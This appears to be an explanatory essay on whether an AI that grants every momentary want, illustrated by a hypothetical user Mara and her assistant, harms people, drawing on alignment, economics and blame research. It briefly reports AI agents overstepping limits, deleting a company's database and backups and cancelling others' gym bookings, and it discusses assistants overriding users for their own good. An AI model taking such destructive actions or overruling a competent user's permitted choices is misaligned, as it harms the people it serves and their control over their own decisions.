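# Whether an AI that satisfied every momentary want would harm people, and what follows for preference satisfaction as a measure of alignment

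## The thought experiment and the terms needed to discuss it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people intend, want or value. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) divides the work into a technical part, which is how to make a machine reliably pursue a chosen goal, and a normative part, which is what goal to choose. One natural answer to the normative question is that an AI should give people what they want. Much existing practice comes close to this. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a book-length study led by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes systems that rely heavily on human preferences, for example by giving users whatever their clicks suggest they want.

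A thought experiment casts doubt on that answer. An AI understands a person perfectly and grants their every wish. The person regrets the results, changes the demands, regrets those results too, and holds the AI responsible throughout. If this is how things would go, either the AI was never aligned with the person in the sense that matters, or alignment with a person does less to guarantee that person's good than one might hope.

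### Mara and her assistant

Mara, a hypothetical user, is a schoolteacher who starts work at half past seven. She has an AI assistant that understands every request exactly as she means it. On Monday, while planning her week, she tells it that she wants to be in bed by eleven. At eleven on Tuesday night, she has watched two episodes of a crime series and asks for another. The assistant reminds her of Monday's plan. She dismisses the reminder, it plays the episode, and she goes to bed at two.

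On Wednesday morning, with a headache and a room full of twelve-year-olds, she regrets it. She says the assistant knows her, so it knew how she would feel and should have refused. She tells it to refuse from now on. When it does so at eleven that night, she is furious, because she is an adult and this is her evening. She cancels the morning's instruction and gets her episode. On Thursday she blames the assistant for giving in so easily and sets a limit of one episode a night. That night's episode ends on a cliffhanger, and she now thinks the limit is worse than either earlier arrangement. On Friday she cancels the series and orders a guitar. On Saturday the guitar stands in a corner of the living room, and she asks why the assistant let her buy it.

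The story combines three claims that are easy to confuse. The first, that indulgence harms, is that getting every momentary want (what she wants at the time of asking) leaves Mara worse off than if some had gone unmet. Whether this is true depends partly on facts about her sleep and what she later thinks of her choices, and partly on what "worse off" means. The second, that revision never ends, is that no amount of adjustment will bring Mara to a demand she is content to leave alone. This resembles the old idea that desire has no end, and six days cannot establish it, because she might still settle down months later.

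The claim that blame moves to the AI is plausible as a prediction of what Mara will say. It is harder to judge whether she is right, because her complaints rest on different standards. On Wednesday morning she faults the assistant for ignoring a regret it could foresee, and on Wednesday night she faults it for giving weight to that same regret. The assistant faces one of these complaints whether it plays the episode or refuses, but that does not make both complaints fair.

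Any of these claims could be true without the others. Someone whose wants keep changing, such as a person who craves a different cuisine every night, isn't necessarily harmed by that. A ruinous want can also be stable, and the person who has it may never revise it. And people sometimes blame their assistants, including human ones, for outcomes that did them no harm.

The scenario can't be credited with confidence to any single author, and is best read as a combination of worries that people usually raise separately. A similar problem appears in a LessWrong forum post, *alignment paradox and a request for harsh criticism*, by a science fiction writer who suspected a flaw in a story's premise. The post argues that an obedient superintelligent tool will produce "monkey's paw" outcomes, in which wishes come true with terrible consequences, and that a tool wise enough to foresee those outcomes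 will refuse to grant the wishes. It also argues that an AI that holds to people's current values would freeze progress, while one that serves their idealized future values would have to force those values on people who now reject them. One reply pointed out that an AI that takes instructions at least lets people change their minds. Another objected that current values already include a wish for progress. The post includes the dilemma between granting and refusing wishes, but it concerns humanity as a whole, and its wishers lack the intelligence to see what they are asking for, whereas Mara knows very well what a short night does to her.

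### How this differs from a genie story

In most stories about wishes that go wrong, the wish is granted as stated but not as intended, a mistake Mara's assistant never makes. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his bread, wine and daughter turn to gold too. Tithonus receives immortality but still ages. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) attribute the trouble to the gap between the stated and intended wish, and find the same gap in today's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks through real accounts and tools. In April 2026, one such agent ran into a problem during a routine job and deleted a company's database and all the backups. Another got its user into a full gym class by canceling other people's reservations. Raghavan and Schneier propose measuring the gap with a "genie coefficient", which tracks how far an agent's actions drift from what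 the person meant.

Mara's assistant would score zero, because she meant the next episode and the next episode came on. Raghavan and Schneier doubt that AI can yet supply the unspoken context that makes a request sensible. The thought experiment assumes that Mara's assistant can, which leaves only the trouble that occurs even when the assistant understands her correctly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a more exact modern genie, the Outcome Pump. The Pump has no mind. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, so the user sees that outcome happen. The user can also assign different reset probabilities to different outcomes. If the chance of a reset is 99% when a fair coin lands heads and 1% when it lands tails, the odds shift from 1:1 to 99:1 in favor of tails.

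The user in the story sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building where their elderly mother is trapped. The Pump cannot take instructions in English, so the user gives it a photograph of her and sets it to favor outcomes in which she is far from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she instead falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and every wish automatically carries a huge penalty for outcomes in which the user presses it. But a burning beam drops out of the sky and flattens the user before they can reach the button, so the penalty does not apply.

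Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is shorthand for everything the wisher cares about, and that the only safe genie is one that shares all the wisher's standards of judgment. One could simply tell such a genie, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for." In a note added in 2024, he stressed that the argument is about how much a machine would need to value, not what a clever machine could understand or predict.

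Suppose, then, that Mara's assistant does share her standards. It is still unclear which ones it should apply at eleven on Tuesday. On Yudkowsky's account, a safe genie shares the values that led the person to make the wish. Those values favor the episode, but the values Mara will apply at half past seven condemn it. "What I should wish for" has no settled meaning until someone decides which of these values to use. A Regret Button would not help her either. The Pump defeats its button by crushing the user. Mara's button would work, but she would press it both on the mornings after the assistant had said yes and on the nights when it said no.

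### Preferences, satisfaction and well-being

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another at a particular time. Preference satisfaction means that the world is as the person prefers, whether or not they feel satisfied. Mara would rather her former pupils did well in life than badly. If they do well and she never hears of it, her preference is satisfied even though she feels nothing. If someone tells her falsely that they are thriving, she feels satisfied but her preference is not met. When she wanted to watch another episode of the crime series and did, that fully satisfied her preference, even if the episode was dull.

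Well-being is what is good for a person. Hedonists think it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists think it consists of getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists point to goods such as health, friendship and knowledge, which benefit people whether or not they care about them. The choice between these theories affects whether indulging Mara counts as harming her. On the crudest desire theory, each wish that comes true adds to her well-being by definition, so the claim that indulgence harms her is close to a contradiction. But Monday's wish for an early night went unmet, and even a crude desire theorist has to say how much that mattered to her well-being.

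### Wanting not to want

People also have wants about their own wants. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this idea its standard form in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or be rid of, a certain first-order desire. But a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving, in order to understand it, without any wish to act on it. Frankfurt therefore introduced a stricter notion, the second-order volition, which is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves a person to act. He thought that having such volitions is essential to being a person.

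Frankfurt called a creature without second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton may reason well and have conflicting desires, but it doesn't care which of them it acts on. He illustrated this with two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving, so if he gives in, he can meaningfully say that it moved him against his will. The wanton addict has the same craving but never considers whether he wants to act on it.

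At eleven on Tuesday Mara may be a mild case of the unwilling addict, someone who wants the episode and wishes she did not want it. If so, an assistant that grants her stronger first-order want and considers nothing else treats her as a wanton. This is a real objection to the assistant, and it does not depend on how she feels on Wednesday, because she has both wants on Tuesday night.

But Mara may not be divided. If she wholeheartedly wants to watch television at eleven and wholeheartedly regrets it the next morning, her first-order and second-order wants agree at each time. The conflict is between what she wants at night and what she wants in the morning, and Frankfurt's distinction does little to explain that. It is also unclear why second-order wants should take priority. Mara could come to wish she were less severe with herself about television, which is a want about a second-order want,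 and the scheme sets no limit on how many further levels there can be.

### Six things an AI could align with

Gabriel lists six possible targets for alignment, mostly considering a single person and a single AI. In the Tuesday night example, how the AI should act depends on which target it is aligned to.

| Target | What the AI does | Mara's assistant at eleven on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | Plays the episode |
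| Expressed intentions | What the user means by the instruction | Plays the episode, since nothing in the request was unclear |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behavior shows that she prefers | Plays the episode, and perhaps lines up the next |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if she were rational and informed | Depends on whether a rational Mara would count tomorrow in full |
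| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for the user | Probably declines, if her sleep matters more than her say over the evening |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that | Depends on how much weight those values give to self-command and how much to freedom |

Carroll and colleagues (2024) remark in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that the AI literature often confuses these targets. They are easy to confuse because a person's instructions, intentions and behavior mostly agree in ordinary use, as Mara's do at eleven on Tuesday. When they agree, an assistant that tries to do what its user wants (the property called intent alignment) will look aligned by all three measures.

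Behavior is the weakest guide of these. Gabriel points to a problem called degeneracy, which is that any observed behavior would be the best choice under many different goals. Mara's late nights could mean that she values crime drama more than sleep, or that she values sleep but has trouble acting on it. No amount of viewing data can settle which is true without some assumption about how rational she is. Gabriel adds that people also choose things that harm them through ignorance, addiction or heavy discounting of the future, and that people with few opportunities learn to want less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

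An informed preference is what a person would prefer if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Using informed preferences instead would address choices that rest on ignorance or poor reasoning, but Mara's choice does not obviously rest on either. The assistant reminded her of Monday's plan, and she knows about the headache. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including self-harm. Some philosophers hold a more demanding view of rationality, under which it would be irrational to devote one's life to counting blades of grass, but Gabriel considers that view too contested to build on.

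He is more hopeful about objective interests. An AI that served them would not help people harm themselves, and he thinks disagreement over the core elements of well-being is fairly narrow. But his examples of those elements include both physical health and autonomy, which conflict on Tuesday night. He ultimately favors values, in the form of principles that can combine some user direction with limits that do not depend on what the user wants.

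None of the six definitions specifies when the target should be assessed. Mara gives instructions on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and her intentions, behavior and perhaps her values differ each day. An engineer who had settled on one target would still have to decide which day's version of it the AI should serve.

### How one person can refuse, accept and regret

Economists have a model that can explain the disagreement between Monday and Tuesday without any change in Mara. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) introduces it with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Asked in February, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours. When April 1 arrives, most people are apt to put the work off. O'Donoghue and Rabin call such preferences present-biased, meaning that a person gives the earlier of two moments more weight relative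 to the later one as the earlier one gets closer.

The formula they use comes from earlier work by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, and by David Laibson. In its simplest form it is

U = u(now) + β × (sum of later u)

Here u is how good or bad a period is when the person lives through it, and U is how the whole stretch of time looks from the present moment. The number β, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the weight on everything that is not happening now. At β = 1 there is no bias. (The full version has a second factor, δ, for ordinary long-run impatience. O'Donoghue and Rabin set it to 1 in their main analysis, which makes it disappear.)

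Suppose the late night gives Mara a pleasure of 6 on Tuesday and discomfort of 10 on Wednesday, and β is 0.5. On Monday both lie in the future, so β shrinks both, and the late night is worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2. She plans to go to bed. At eleven on Tuesday the pleasure is immediate and counts in full, while the discomfort still counts by half, so the late night is worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1. She asks for the episode. On Wednesday the pleasure is over and the discomfort counts in full, so the value is −10 and she regrets staying up. Her ranking of the two evenings flipped between Monday and Tuesday even though the pleasure, the discomfort and β stayed the same.

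The reversal occurs across a range of values. Mara plans against the late night whenever its pleasure is smaller than its later harm, and she gives in whenever the pleasure is larger than β times that harm. With these values, any pleasure between 5 and 10 produces the reversal. She would turn down a pleasure of 4 on both days and accept a pleasure of 12 on both.

Mara is left with −10 on Wednesday whether the evening's pleasure was 6 or 12, because the pleasure is over by then. A miserable morning is therefore poor evidence of a mistake. Regret, as a judgment that another choice would have been better, requires her to weigh the evening against the morning, and a pleasure of 12 outweighs the morning's −10 while a pleasure of 6 does not. An assistant that treated every miserable morning as regret would talk her out of some evenings that were worth having.

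O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, propose judging such cases by "long-run utility", which amounts to setting β to 1. The late night then has a utility of 6 − 10 = −4, and the better party 12 − 10 = +2. They concede that economists have no agreed standard here. Setting β to 1 gives Mara's judgment on Monday priority over her judgment on Tuesday, a choice that arithmetic can't justify.

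How Mara would use her assistant also depends on whether she expects the flip. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's terms, a naive person believes on Monday that she will still want an early night on Tuesday, so she has no reason to arrange anything. A sophisticated person knows that she will give in, and may ask on Monday for a lock that she cannot undo. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that most people are a bit of both. Self-knowledge can also hurt. In their model of an activity that a person does exactly once and enjoys immediately, sophisticated people, rather than naive ones, can suffer severe losses from even a slight bias, because someone who expects to give in later has less reason to wait.

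Present bias accounts well for Mara's week up to Thursday. It does not explain why she switched from a crime series to a guitar on Friday, because β affects only how heavily she weighs the present against the future. Either her tastes changed or she misjudged what they would be. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that economists are prone to attribute behavior to present bias when it has other sources, among them habit and "projection bias", the tendency to mispredict one's own future tastes. Mara may have ordered the guitar because she badly wanted to play it on Friday and could not imagine losing interest by Saturday.

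## The view that the AI did its job and the regret belongs to the user

Mara's assistant understood her request, reminded her of the plan she was about to break, and then did as she said. One response to the thought experiment is that nobody should ask more of an aligned AI. On this view, Mara slept too little because she chose to stay up, and if she regrets it on Wednesday, the responsibility is hers. People who see a failure of alignment here expect the assistant to make her life go well, which is a different and much larger job than doing what she wants.

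### Trying to do what someone wants

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition, called intent alignment, concerns the AI's motive rather than its competence. Suppose an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The AI is still aligned, because it was trying to get the fruit the operator wanted. Learning about the oranges would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano allowed that an aligned AI could miss a harmful side effect or make moral and psychological mistakes.

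Mara's assistant does more than this definition requires, because it is also never wrong about what she wants. Tuesday's reminder is consistent with the definition too. Christiano expected an aligned AI to decide when to check with its operator by weighing how much the decision matters, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be. By that test, one reminder about the previous day's plan seems about right, but one every ten minutes would be too many.

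The definition alone doesn't show that the assistant did its job. Christiano admitted that "what the operator wants" is an even more troublesome phrase than "trying". Mara wanted an early night on Monday, so an assistant that held her to it on Tuesday would also, in a sense, be trying to do what she wanted. The conclusion that nothing went wrong needs the further premise that what counts is what she wants when she asks. Most of the philosophical arguments for this view are arguments for that premise.

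Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on alignment, objected that so narrow a definition obscures some urgent problems. An AI that sincerely tries to please people could give them options that parts of their motivation cannot resist, such as stronger versions of today's addictive games and social media. Christiano answered that these problems are real but separate, and that nobody should use a definition to settle which problems matter most. Mara's crime series is a mild example of what Dai had in mind. If Christiano is right, we can fairly call her assistant aligned, but that is no reason to ignore the problem with how she spends her evenings.

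Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and its economic effects, similarly separates alignment from moral achievement. He expects people with aligned AIs to use them mostly for their own consumption, because that is how they already spend their money. In the spending breakdown he relies on, a typical American household gave about 3% to gifts and charity. Most people also dislike animal suffering but eat meat anyway. He thinks of aligned AIs as servants that follow their users' personal wishes, and he warns that this makes the moral value of building them uncertain.

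Barnett is concerned with harm to others, but his distinction also applies to harm to oneself. If an AI can be aligned with someone who eats meat despite disliking animal suffering, it can be aligned with someone who stays up late despite disliking headaches. His argument about the market applies less well. He thinks few people would buy an AI that served all of humanity, much as few employers would hire a worker who did. But one reader replied that people might gladly buy an AI that tricked them into keeping to their exercise plans, and Mara could be such a customer on Monday.

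*Sorry, You Should Not Command the Aligned AI* (Vlach and Schmidt, 2025) states the view most bluntly, in a short dialogue set in a restaurant. The dialogue considers only one AI and one person. One speaker defines the AI as aligned if it pursues the goal it is given without altering that goal to suit its own intentions. The definition leaves aside how far the AI should fill in the gaps in a vague goal and when it should stop and ask. The other speaker objects that people want things they don't need, and asks how alignment could then guarantee good outcomes. The first speaker answers that it can't. People can end up in a bad state with an aligned AI, but the speaker calls this misuse and says the fault is theirs.

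"Misuse" is the wrong word for what Mara does. Misusing a tool normally means using it for something it isn't for, or against someone else, and playing television is an ordinary use of an assistant. "Incompetence", the other word the dialogue considers, is closer, but it doesn't quite fit because she knows how to go to bed. Using either word also assumes that the bad state is her fault, which is the point in dispute.

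### Why her own want might be the one that counts

The economist and game theorist John Harsanyi used the term "preference autonomy" for the principle that people are the judges of their own good. He wrote in 1982 that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences." De Vita finds this answer disturbing but notes in *Individual preferences and social justice* that it remains immensely influential in welfare economics. If Harsanyi is right, an assistant that refuses Mara for her own good is claiming to know something about her good that her preferences do not settle.

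Harsanyi only partly supports this view, however. According to *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, he argued in 1997 that informed preferences should replace actual ones for normative purposes. That change may make little difference to Mara's preferences on Tuesday, because she already knows about the headache. A bigger difficulty is that her preferences on Wednesday are as much her own as those on Tuesday, and the principle does not rank them.

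Paternalism means overriding or restricting a person's choice for her own good. John Stuart Mill's case against it avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on a theory of what is good for her. In *On Liberty* (1859) he held that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. Friends may warn, argue and plead, but the decision stays with the person. One of his reasons was that outsiders usually know less about someone's life than the person living it, so their interference tends to go wrong. That reason doesn't apply in the thought experiment, because Mara's assistant understands her completely. But Mill also thought that a way of living has value partly because the person chose it, and that reason applies however well the assistant understands her.

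Still, Mill wrote about compulsion, and a friend who won't fetch another bottle of wine hasn't compelled anyone. The assistant's refusal is like the friend's if Mara can start the episode herself. But if only the assistant can control the television, refusing is closer to locking the wine away, and Mill's argument applies more strongly.

Mill also excluded children and people who cannot yet look after themselves. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) begins with two American teenagers who took their own lives in 2024 and 2025, after each had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot and told it of suicidal thoughts. Their families blamed the chatbots and sued the companies. A reader can accept Mill's view and still think that "the regret belongs to the user" is no defense in such cases. That defense is about competent adults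 making choices whose consequences they can bear, and it becomes less convincing as a user gets younger or more desperate.

The economist Robert Sugden offers the argument that best fits Mara, because he assumes that people's preferences may never be coherent. Economists usually justify markets by saying that they satisfy people's preferences, but that justification fails if those preferences shift with mood and context. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden proposes that people's interest is in opportunity, meaning the chance to satisfy whatever preferences they want to act on when the time comes. He compares the consumer to a sovereign, who expresses her will and is obeyed by her subjects, rather than submitting her preferences to an observer for weighing.

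This requires a reason for Mara on Monday to care about opportunities that only Mara on Tuesday will want. Sugden answers with what he calls the responsible agent, a person who thinks of her future preferences as her own, even when she can't predict them or would rather not have them. She need not approve of them, but she leaves future decisions to her future self. She also takes responsibility for her choices, so she doesn't complain to others about how they turn out. Under Sugden's theory, Mara can therefore contradict herself as often as she likes, but she gives up blaming the assistant.

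Sugden (2007), in *The value of opportunities over time when preferences are unstable*, argues that the opportunity to make a series of individually reasonable choices has value even when the series leads to unambiguous loss. Suppose Mara sells her guitar cheaply on Sunday and buys it back at full price a week later. She has the same guitar and less money, but Sugden would still see value in her opportunity to make both trades.

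The economist Christian Schubert objects in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015), to which Sugden replied in a paper of the same title, that this responsible person is not a convincing role model. People who are unsure what they will want later often try to restrain themselves, and Sugden's ideal agent never does. *Taking psychology seriously*, a later critique, calls his proposal a step in the right direction that still draws too little on psychology. Sugden concedes that some people would choose outside restraints, for example against an impulse to consume something harmful and addictive, and that his criterion may need amending for them, but he maintains that such cases are exceptional.

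Requests for restraint may be exceptional in a supermarket, but Mara makes one on Wednesday morning and another on Thursday. Sugden also designed his criterion for public policy, where the question is whether the state should hold a person to an earlier wish. Mara's assistant is not a state, and she can dismiss it. But it does resemble the market Sugden describes, which sells people ways to bind themselves and also ways to escape. The assistant helps her set a restraint in the morning and undo it at night. Sugden's theory explains why this isn't a malfunction, but it is little help to Mara if she wants a restraint that she can't undo so easily.

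### When a complaint against the assistant is fair

The assistant can play the episode or refuse, and the next day Mara can judge that it chose the better or worse option. The table shows what follows if only the want she has when she asks counts.

| What the assistant does | What Mara thinks the next day | Is a complaint fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the episode | It was worth the tiredness | No |
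| Plays the episode | Going to bed would have been better | Only if the assistant withheld something, pressed her, or ignored an order still in force |
| Refuses | Going to bed was better | Not about the outcome, but she can object that it overruled her |
| Refuses | The episode would have been better | Yes, because she lost both the evening and the decision |

Tuesday belongs in the second row. The assistant kept no secrets about her plan, did not tempt her, and had not been told to refuse her, so her complaint on Wednesday morning is unfair. Her complaint on Wednesday night is also unfair, because the assistant was following her own instruction and gave way once she canceled it. Whether it should have let her cancel depends on how much weight a commitment made in advance should carry. By the same reasoning, it is also unfair of her to blame the assistant on Thursday for giving way.

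The exceptions in the second row matter in practice. If the assistant had started the next episode before she asked, or told her that everyone at work was talking about the ending, it would have helped create the want it then satisfied, so it couldn't defend itself by saying that she wanted to watch.

The view looks weakest in the third row. Suppose the assistant refuses, Mara sulks and sleeps, and in the morning she thanks it. The view implies that the assistant still wronged her slightly, which is odd, since the only person who could complain doesn't want to. A defender can reply that people sometimes forgive an intrusion because it turned out well, and that forgiving it doesn't give anyone permission to do it again. This seems right about a neighbor who lets himself in to turn off the oven, but less clearly right about an assistant that knew beforehand that Mara would thank it.

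### What the assistant could foresee

That last case raises a problem for the whole view, because Mara's assistant understands her well enough to know, or nearly know, how she will feel on Wednesday. People often hold someone responsible for a result he could foresee and did nothing to prevent.

People usually compare the AI to a bartender who keeps serving a drunk customer, but each drink worsens the customer's judgment, while Mara is only tired. The law on serving drunk customers also often mainly protects other people. Many American states let a drunk driver's victims sue the bar that served him, but the drinker usually has a harder time getting compensation for his own injuries. The comparison would be closer if Mara's lack of sleep endangered her pupils.

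Financial services offer a better comparison, because they separate two jobs that Mara's assistant combines. Under European rules, an adviser who recommends an investment must check that it suits the client. A broker who only carries out the client's own order for a simple product generally doesn't have to. On Tuesday the assistant acts as a broker, but if it suggests a new series on Thursday, it acts as an adviser. This supports holding it to a higher standard for what it suggests than for what it is told to do. The comparison is still slightly too generous to the assistant, because a broker can be excused partly for knowing little about his client's life, and the assistant knows everything about Mara's.

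Foresight alone can't be enough for blame, or a librarian who lends a thriller to a known insomniac would be partly responsible for the lost sleep. It does plausibly create a duty to speak. The assistant reminded Mara of her plan, but she may not have known how likely she was to regret staying up. If the assistant had information showing that she regrets four late nights in five, and she believes she regrets one in five, then it failed to tell her something relevant to her choice. She could fairly complain about that even on the view that the decision was hers, and the assistant could have avoided the complaint by telling her in one sentence on Tuesday night.

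Defenders of the view argue that once the AI has warned the user, refusing because of a forecast is paternalism, however good the forecast. Mill considered someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the danger is only a risk, and he is an adult in his right mind who has heard the warning, Mill thought he should be free to cross. Mara has also heard the warning, and she isn't mistaken about what she is choosing.

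In the earlier example, a poor evening leaves Mara 4 worse off overall and a good one leaves her 2 better off. If the assistant is 80% sure that tonight is a poor one, refusing her request leaves her better off by 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.8 on average. Someone who still favors granting it has to say that making the decision herself is worth more than 2.8 to Mara, or that its value can't be weighed on the same scale. Both positions are defensible, but anyone who holds either one accepts that granting her requests sometimes harms her, and believes she has the right to take that risk.

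Refusal has a drawback that the sum leaves out. Mara and the assistant both learn something if it plays the episode and she regrets it, but if it refuses, she can't show that she wouldn't have regretted watching. At 80% confidence, the assistant would be wrong on about twenty refusals in a hundred, and she couldn't tell which. That is a reason to be slow to act on forecasts of regret, though it becomes weaker as the forecasts approach certainty, and the thought experiment leads readers to imagine that they do.

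### How people assign blame in experiments

The thought experiment also includes a prediction that Mara will blame the assistant for whatever happens. Economists and psychologists have studied how blame shifts when one person passes a choice to another. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each or an unfair one that gave A and B 9 each and the other two players 1 each. A could also let B choose. One of the two players who stood to lose could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

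When A chose the unfair split, A lost 4.27 points on average. When A delegated the choice to B and B chose the unfair split, A lost only 1.31 and B lost 3.96. The players seem to have anticipated this, since only 17% of those in A's role delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. Delegating to a die shifted less blame. A lost 2.98 points when the die landed on the unfair split, compared with 4.64 when A chose it directly.

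Mara's position on Tuesday is different because she made the choice and the assistant carried it out. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest dividing responsibility for a bad result according to how much each player's move raised its probability. Suppose Mara asks for a late episode on half of all evenings, and the assistant always agrees. Her request raises the chance of a late night from 50% to 100%, so all of the responsibility is hers. If the assistant instead agrees to only half of her requests, the chance starts at 25%, rises to 50% when she asks, and reaches 100% when the assistant agrees. She then bears one third of the responsibility and the assistant bears two thirds.

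So an assistant that begins to use its judgment takes on blame for every evening it gives in, which may be why Mara's complaint on Thursday sounds less absurd than the one on Wednesday morning. The measure is flawed as an account of who is really responsible, because it would assign no responsibility to a hired criminal who never turns down a job. It is meant to predict punishment, and Bartling and Fischbacher found that it did so better than measures based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions.

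People do not always assign blame by the probability measure, either. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* describes experiments in which a lawmaker passes a decision to an agency that is powerless to change the outcome. By that measure, the lawmaker should keep all the blame, but participants blamed the lawmaker significantly less than one who acted directly. If the same holds for software, people may blame Mara somewhat less when an assistant operates the television for her, even if it always obeys.

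However, all these studies involve harm to others, whereas Mara harms herself, which seems to weaken the motive for delegating a choice. Steffel, Williams and Perrmann-Graham (2016), in *Research gives insight into why delegation occurs*, linked managers' reluctance to delegate to a fear of being blamed for what their employees then do. In one of their experiments, described in Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*, participants imagined booking a hotel for themselves or for their boss. They were more likely to leave the choice to an office manager when the room was for the boss, especially if the available hotels were poor, and even if the boss would never learn who had chosen. Across the experiments, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice for someone else as one for themselves. They also delegated only to people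 with the authority to take responsibility, which an AI assistant probably lacks.

*Delegating Decisions* (Steffel and Williams, 2017) comes nearest to Mara's case. The study asked 196 people to imagine ordering ice cream when only their fourth and fifth favorite flavors were left, and then disliking what they got. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who imagined choosing for themselves rated their own responsibility at 5.91 and the server's at 1.69. When they imagined asking the server to choose, their own rating fell to 4.52 and the server's rose to 3.27, so they still held themselves more responsible than the server. The disappointment was imaginary, and no server knows a customer as Mara's assistant knows her. Still, the results make it hard to treat Mara's total transfer of blame as the normal reaction.

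Experiments with AI give similar results when the human gives exact orders. Carro and Lagnado told participants about a user whose AI stole money by hacking bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants put the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose the method, the user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. Ratings of how far each could have foreseen the harm shifted in the same direction. Mara ordered a particular episode on Tuesday, so most people would presumably blame her. If she had said "help me unwind" and let the assistant choose how, they might well blame the assistant. The comparison is rough, since hacking is a crime with victims and staying up late is not. When Carro and Lagnado added a negligent developer to the story, the user's blame fell while the AI's hardly changed, so people might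 sympathize more with Mara if she complained about the company.

A dismissed reminder probably counts against her as well. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let 633 Americans pay to punish people who had kept 100 points for themselves instead of giving 40 of them to a climate charity. Punishers spent an average of 5.41 points on someone who had received no advice, 4.34 on someone who had followed advice to be selfish, and 6.12 on someone who had ignored advice to be generous. The punishment did not differ by whether the advice came from a human or from GPT-4, but punishers held selfish people more responsible for following an AI's advice than for following a human's.

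*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful lending mistake, with no sign of which member was at fault. They assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. Participants who imagined being that human also assigned themselves more responsibility when the other member was an AI, with ratings rising from 45 to 56 in one study. The best-fitting explanation was that people see an AI as less free to act otherwise.

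This counts against the prediction that blame shifts to the machine, though not decisively. Carro and Lagnado note that earlier results are mixed, and that with self-driving cars people tend to blame the human less than the system. None of these researchers studied someone who got what she asked for and then regretted it. Some real users have told a chatbot that it made them act badly, so reactions like Mara's do occur. But the experiments suggest that onlookers would mostly side with the assistant.

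They would do so largely because she gave a clear order, and a very good assistant might make clear orders rare. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people instruct machines to do tasks on which cheating paid. People requested more cheating when they could get the machine to cheat without telling it precisely what to do. Leib and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of that work, attribute this to ambiguity, which gives people an excuse. Staying up late isn't dishonest, but Mara would have a similar excuse if her assistant could tell that she wanted another episode and played it without being asked. The assistant would still be trying to do what she wanted, so it would be just as aligned by Christiano's definition, but it would be much harder to tell her on Wednesday that the choice had been hers.

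## The view that a fully aligned AI would weigh a whole life or an informed self

On Tuesday night Mara wanted another episode. She also wanted, or would want within a few hours, to face her class with a clear head. The assistant gave her the episode, but for the second want it only mentioned Monday's plan. A defender of preference satisfaction can say that alignment failed here, because an assistant that understands Mara perfectly knows about all her wants and should have weighed them all. On this view, the AI in the thought experiment is only partly aligned, so the result should not be blamed on alignment.

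The view comes in two forms. An AI could add up how well Mara's wants are satisfied over her whole life, and so not satisfy a want if doing so would frustrate many others. Or it could work out what she would want if she knew more and thought more clearly, and satisfy that instead.

### Adding up a life

*The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood, 2005) defends a very simple version of the sum. It counts only basic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake, so Mara's desire to find the remote control doesn't count. Each satisfied basic desire is good for her, and each unsatisfied one is bad for her, in proportion to its strength. The value of her life is the total. The theory uses the desires she actually has, however ignorant or foolish they are.

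Critics object that people often want things that are bad for them. Heathwood's first example is a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. Heathwood replies that something can be good in itself and still bad for what it leads to. He compares two short stretches of the man's life, one in which he has drunk and one in which he is still parched, both ending before any illness begins. The stretch with the drink is plainly better, so quenching the thirst was good in itself. It was bad overall because the sickness frustrated many other wants. Heathwood says the same about someone who skips the dentist while knowing that he needs the drilling, which is closer to Mara's situation.

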